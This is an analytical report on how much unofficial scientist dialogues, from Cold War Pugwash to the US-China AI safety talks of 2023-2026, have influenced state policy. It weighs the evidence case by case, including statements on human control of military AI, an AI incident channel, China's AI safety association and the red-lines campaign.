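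Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), historians of Pugwash, cite a distinction between direct and indirect influence on state policy. Indirect influence is especially hard to disprove, because an idea can spread through so many people that anyone who once held it can claim some credit.

The publisher of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a book on these movements, concedes in its description that many believe the activists had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a more recent book, praises the organisation's Cold War achievements but calls its impact on world politics "modest".

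Evangelista also lists other causes, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and popular protest. Protest is relevant to the House vote of 1986. About a million people had gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, so representatives already knew that voters cared about the issue without hearing it from seismologists.

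On a cautious reading, scientists rarely make leaders want an agreement. At their best, they explain to leaders who already have reasons to want one why a particular limit would help, or show them that it can be checked.

### What the successes had in common

The two successes shared several conditions, which AI dialogues meet only in part.

| Condition | Missile defence | Nuclear testing | AI safety dialogues |
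|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Soviet scientists and their superiors knew the leadership | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Some ties to Chinese ministries, weak ties to the White House |
| Leaders already inclined to act | Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement | Gorbachev had already stopped testing | Both governments want talks, but neither has adopted the red lines |
| Frequent, trusting contact | Conferences plus informal meetings | Visits and workshops over several years | Five IDAIS sessions since 2023, with a core of regulars |
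| A way to check compliance | Large radars and launch sites | Seismic stations | Under development |

Doubters took part in the missile-defence case but apparently not in the testing case, so success seems not to have required them. Both successes did depend on people who could reach the top of the Soviet state, so claim B, about access to power, is more damaging to the AI dialogues than claim A.

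The contact itself may also be worth less today. Pugwash was valuable partly because its members had almost no other way to talk. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American researchers already have many connections, so one more meeting is less special. But wide contact between ordinary researchers doesn't guarantee that anybody is discussing how to prevent a catastrophe.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

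The first difficulty is that AI scientists have to persuade the American government as well as Chinese leaders. Before 1972, American officials already favoured limits on missile defence, so Cold War scientists mainly had to persuade Moscow, where a few people could decide. On AI, the American executive has rejected the international enforcement the scientists want, so changing the American position looks more like the six-year campaign for a test moratorium.

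**Private developers** increase the number of people who must agree to a limit. Cold War governments owned the missiles and warheads they were negotiating about, but companies own the most capable AI models, so a government that accepts a limit still has to impose it on firms that can lobby against it. However, a company can act sooner than a state, and its researchers may get a hearing from the chief executive that no Cold War physicist could expect from a general secretary.

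Speed is harder to overcome. Eight years passed between the delegation head's change of mind and the ABM Treaty, and ten between the seismic stations and the test-ban treaty. The IDAIS scientists began meeting in 2023, and less than three years later a model had reached their red line for cyberattacks, by OpenAI's own rating. Institutions can move fast when a leader wants them to, as the Soviet Academy did in 1986. But dialogue participants can't count on a leader like Gorbachev appearing in time, so their proposals have to be ready before a crisis or a new leader makes officials receptive.

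The **means of checking compliance** are also much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, which give off physical signals. In 1989 Velikhov arranged an experiment on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where a detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear warhead 70 metres away. American negotiators had previously argued that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection.

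AI has no such signal. A large data centre is easy to see, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are running a customer service chatbot or training a model that could cross a red line. Developers can also copy a finished model as easily as any other file.

Von Hippel and colleagues concluded that international demonstrations and visits to key facilities attract much more attention from governments and the public than papers do. For AI, that would favour a joint experiment over another joint statement. For instance, American and Chinese engineers could try to confirm what a cooperating data centre had trained without learning anything else about the model. The seismic stations could similarly detect a nuclear explosion without exposing the bomb's design. The scientists in Venice called for research on such verification methods, including software audit trails and mechanisms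 built into AI chips, and for funding for safety and verification to grow eventually to a third of AI research and development.

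## What unofficial AI talks have changed in state positions

Historians still disagree about what the Cold War scientists achieved, even with access to archives. The official files on AI are closed, and the earliest event in question took place only in 2023. Still, four steps that governments took or backed have been linked to unofficial talks, the people who attend them or a competing cause. A fifth case is a campaign whose deadline is near.

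| Case | Date | Claimed cause | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Years of Track II talks | Jack Shanahan, a participant |
| Agreement to restore US–China military talks | November 2023 | Ideas that officials tried out in Track II talks | Sarah Beran, an official at the time |
| China's AI safety association | February 2025 | Persistent work by scientists and policy experts | Singer and colleagues |
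| Official AI talks and an incident channel | May and September 2026 | The shock of the Mythos model | The Geopolitechs writer, a Track II participant |
| Agreed red lines for AI | Wanted by the end of 2026 | The Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nobody, since there is no agreement yet |

### How to trace influence

Political scientists use process tracing to test whether one event led to another in a single case. They divide the claimed chain of events into steps, then work out what evidence they would expect to find at each step if the claim were true and if it were false.

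| Step | If the dialogue mattered | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The idea came up in the dialogue before officials adopted it | Officials already held it or got it elsewhere |
| Delivery | A participant took it to someone working on the decision | Participants met only officials with no part in the decision |
| Drafting | The official text repeats unusual wording or distinctions | The text uses phrases common in the field |
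| Timing | Policy moved soon after delivery | Policy moved after an election, a crisis or a new product |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a dialogue influenced a decision. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the dialogue mattered | Chance if it didn't | Estimate if found | Estimate if not found |
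|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea came up in the dialogue first | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| An official memo credits the dialogue | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| A participant claims credit | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |

A government memo crediting a dialogue would almost prove that it changed the state's position, but failing to find one is weak evidence against the claim because governments keep such papers secret. The order of events can also be checked. If officials adopted an idea before anyone raised it in the dialogue, they almost certainly didn't get it there, but adopting it afterwards does little to show that they did.

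Most claims of influence for the AI dialogues are of the third kind, including Shanahan's and Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that governments had used the IDAIS statements in making policy. Participants know what happened at the meetings, but they rarely see how a government reached its decision, and they have reasons to think their time was well spent. Their claims are therefore weak evidence that the dialogues influenced policy.

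### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

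Shanahan told KPBS that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on this topic. The report itself makes the more modest claim that informal talks helped prepare the way. That is much easier to believe, because dialogue can help with an agreement that governments would have reached anyway.

Some of the expected evidence exists. Unofficial talks on military AI had gone on for years before the Lima meeting, so the timing fits. Shanahan's group also had access to officials, since its American members met with the Pentagon before they went to Thailand in May 2024. But public accounts of that group describe work on autonomous weapons and testing standards, not on who may order a nuclear launch. He may have had another series in mind, such as the one on AI and nuclear stability supported by the Hong Kong foundation CUSEF.

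There are also simpler explanations. The Pentagon had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only Beijing still had to agree. It may not have needed much persuading, since no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The two presidents also had reason to want a result from their final meeting, and their officials had been discussing AI directly since Geneva.

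The evidence that Track II talks helped is therefore **weak to moderate**, and no public evidence supports the claim that the statement was impossible without them. The evidence for both claims would be stronger if a Chinese official remembered getting the idea from a dialogue, or if an early draft contained wording from one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a second agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is a looser commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. "SI" stands for super intelligence,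 the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The two governments also describe the result differently. China's foreign ministry said the countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent's own wording narrowed from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". Nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

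Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might approve whatever the system suggested.

Unofficial groups have worked for years on definitions of this kind. If officials were drawing on that work, an explanation of the new rule would probably show it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has published one, so whether officials used the unofficial work in drafting the rule remains untested.

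The principle has at least survived a change of president, although Trump discarded much of Biden's AI policy. This suggests that both governments hold it for reasons of their own. If it had depended on contacts between particular experts and the Biden administration, it would more likely have lapsed, as the Geneva channel did.

### Restoring the military talks

Beran gives a more specific account, in which the influence runs in the opposite direction. She was in the White House when Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022. She told KPBS that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level at which talks might resume and the subjects they might cover. Officials then took the results into formal channels and negotiated. At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks.

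Beran's account is better evidence than Shanahan's because she was describing what she and her colleagues did in government. She is not a neutral witness, though, because she will be the next president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. She also doesn't name the dialogues that officials used or say how the Chinese participants responded.

By her account, the White House already wanted to resume the talks. Track II let it find out what Beijing might accept without making an offer that Beijing could reject in public. This may have saved time or embarrassment, but it didn't give the American government a new aim. Showing that Track II changed China's position would require evidence that Chinese leaders were unwilling before they heard the ideas and willing afterwards.

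Beijing may have had other reasons to agree. The two governments were preparing a summit and wanted calmer relations, and military talks are a standard part of such efforts. American officials could also have tried out the same ideas through an embassy. Without an account from the Chinese side, it is impossible to tell how much the unofficial talks contributed.

There is strong evidence that officials used Track II, but very weak evidence that it changed what either state wanted. The case concerned military contacts in general, so it shows what unofficial talks can do for a government but provides little evidence about AI.

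The two militaries are still holding the restored talks, and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed an agenda for their 2027 working group. The Chinese defence ministry's account doesn't mention AI. Serving officers from both countries therefore have a regular meeting, which the AI dialogues lack, but they apparently use it to discuss ships and aircraft.

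Beran's case also suggests a limit to what organisers can achieve by changing the guest list. Well-connected participants were useful to the White House because it had something to ask. Scott Kennedy told KPBS that Track II talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground for new engagements. That offers more hope when governments are looking for a way to resume official talks than when they aren't.

### China's AI safety association

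The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-researched of the five cases. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They attribute its founding to "policy entrepreneurs", people who push an idea through a political system over several years, and name Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have all signed IDAIS statements. The researchers aren't complete outsiders, because one of the three, Oliver Guest, had also co-written the 2023 guide for dialogue organisers.

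They trace the idea through several stages:

1. A small group of Chinese scientists began to voice concern about AI safety in the late 2010s.
2. In 2023 prominent Chinese experts signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and others went to the Bletchley summit. This made safety a more legitimate subject in China, though still less important than economic growth.
3. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes.
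4. Chinese experts with international contacts designed a counterpart that suited politics at home, and launched it beside the Paris summit in February 2025.

The origin and delivery steps look sound here, since the experts had the idea first and several of them had routes into government. But Bletchley was an official summit and the statement on extinction was an open letter, so the dialogues share the credit with other international contacts.

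The association's structure fits what Singer and colleagues saw as Beijing's main motive, gaining a place in global discussions. The association doesn't test models itself. Its members include a research centre under the industry ministry that has little background in AI and also provides testing services for military industry. Scientists free to choose the members would probably not have chosen this centre, and the researchers suggest it may be there to speak for industrial development and balance the members who care most about safety.

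Both explanations can be true. The experts had a design ready, and the government had its own use for one. The government also avoided choosing among rival institutions, because the association is a network of existing bodies.

China's behaviour changed modestly. It had preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, but through the association it showed it would also deal with other countries' safety institutes. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, this engagement hadn't led to serious safety tests of China's own advanced models. They thought a speech by Xi suggested that the association might be influencing the leadership, but this is a guess based on public language.

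There is fairly strong evidence that worried experts shaped the association, but much weaker evidence that they changed Chinese policy on dangerous AI. The case complicates claim A, which is about participants who already shared the worry. People who agreed from the start got an institution founded, with backing from a government that didn't need to share their fears.

### The return of official AI talks

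The official AI talks lapsed after one meeting in Geneva in 2024. They came back in stages:

- **7 May 2026:** Asked about press reports of new talks, China's foreign ministry said it had no information, according to Geopolitechs.
- **19 May:** The ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between the two governments. The White House had not yet announced it formally.
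- **20 September:** Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in New York. It was part of trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.
- **23–25 September:** During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
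- **10 November:** Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

The November round was scheduled for the 27th. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, said both governments had confirmed it and that their teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda, the topics and who would attend. There is no public confirmation that the round took place, so its participants and any results are unknown. The lack of news doesn't mean it was cancelled, since China's commerce ministry didn't describe the September talks until four days after they were held. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was a separate event.

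#### Why the talks came back

The Geopolitechs writer suggests that the launch of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened Washington into talking. The suggestion is more credible than most because the writer takes part in Track II dialogues and might be expected to credit them instead.

When Bessent explained the planned talks on CNBC in May, he said AI models were gaining power quickly and gave Mythos as his first example. According to Geopolitechs, he wanted the two countries to agree on ways to keep such models away from non-state actors.

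The timing is also evidence against the dialogues being the main cause. Unofficial exchanges stayed fairly active while official American engagement was, in the writer's words, "largely frozen", so they can't easily explain why the freeze ended in April 2026. The exchanges might still be the reason officials had ideas ready when it did.

Washington had practical motives too. The writer lists several that follow from treating models like Mythos as dangerous:

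- If the United States makes its companies wait for safety reviews, Chinese developers catch up, unless China imposes similar reviews.
- If the United States locks its best models away and China doesn't, criminals and terrorists can get equivalent models from China.
- The two countries might want to limit each other's use of such models in cyberwarfare or against civilian infrastructure.

None of these requires an official to have read a scientists' statement. They depend on China being close behind, and Anthropic's chief executive put the gap at six to twelve months that spring. Chow reported that some former officials also valued the talks as a source of intelligence.

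Trump sounded doubtful about agreeing on guardrails in a Fox News interview after the Beijing summit. He said it was hard to do with a competitor, then added that "we want to have some guardrails". It would be difficult to find the scientists' influence in these remarks.

#### Where the agenda came from

Dialogue participants can more plausibly claim to have influenced the content of the official talks. In unofficial meetings before May 2026, American experts proposed systems for reporting AI incidents across borders and cooperation on testing, without either side revealing its core models. Six months later, close versions of both ideas were among Bessent's aims, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

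Both ideas appeared in the dialogues before Bessent listed them, and the match is close, but neither idea is distinctive. Governments have used direct lines for dangerous incidents since the Cold War, and the US government's own centre already tests models. Bessent's list omits the more unusual proposals, such as a switch that could shut down any advanced model. Officials may have taken only the mild ideas from the dialogues, or they may have arrived at those ideas by themselves.

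Chinese scientists in the unofficial dialogues seem less well placed to get their ideas to government negotiators than they were in 2024. China's foreign ministry led its side at that year's Geneva talks, supported by the science ministry and the main AI regulators. In 2026 the talks moved to trade officials on the Chinese side and the Treasury on the American side. The scientists' known ties are mostly with the foreign and science ministries, so the talks have moved away from the offices where they are most likely to be heard. That could change if He Lifeng's team asks them for help.

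The evidence that unofficial talks brought back the official ones is therefore weak, and Mythos is the better explanation. The unofficial talks may have influenced the agenda, but this is unproven. Details of the incident channel would allow a better test. Public statements don't specify who will staff it or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Participants have published proposals on both points, which outsiders can compare with the official rules if the governments ever release any.

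### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

The influence of a conversation is hard to trace, but the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have published their glossary of AI terms. Anyone can look for its definitions in later official documents, including American technical standards, Chinese standards and the two governments' accounts of their talks.

A fair test would look only for wording and distinctions that the two teams added themselves, because an official might have taken a matching definition from the government agency that first published it. If several of these additions appeared together in an official text, coincidence would be a poor explanation, and a citation would prove the connection.

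Unofficial experts spent years on shared definitions, but there is little visible sign that the two governments have adopted them. Yaqi Li noted that the glossary has no established route to the federal standards agency. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence, so the two governments don't consistently use the same name for the subject they are discussing.

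There is no public evidence that officials have adopted the glossary, even though adoption would be easier to detect here than in any of the other cases. Interpreters and junior officials may still consult it without saying so, and the people who wrote it understand one another better.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. As of late November 2026, they had not done so and were almost certain to miss the deadline.

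The American position is the most obvious obstacle. Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in the same month the campaign started, and Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

China wants the United Nations to play the central role, and some analysts there fear that a deal with Washington alone would weaken China's standing as a voice for developing countries, according to Geopolitechs. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A worldwide agreement, which Washington rejects, would suit Beijing better than the bilateral one that Washington would find easier.

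The Shenzhen understanding on military AI comes closest to what the campaign wanted, because it names something that AI systems must not be allowed to do. But it covers two countries, exists only in spoken accounts and has no published means of checking. It is also more likely to have come from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons than from a campaign for global rules.

Some American politicians now want stricter limits on AI than the campaign does. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligent machines. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". She was responding to Wang's essay, and nothing in the report of her remarks connects them with the Global Call.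 The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January, after the deadline.

The campaign has had **no effect yet**, because so far there is no official act it could have caused. It may still have made the idea of red lines more familiar to officials who will need it later, but that kind of influence is the hardest to trace. Trump and Xi have one more chance to meet this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their remaining business there is mainly tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
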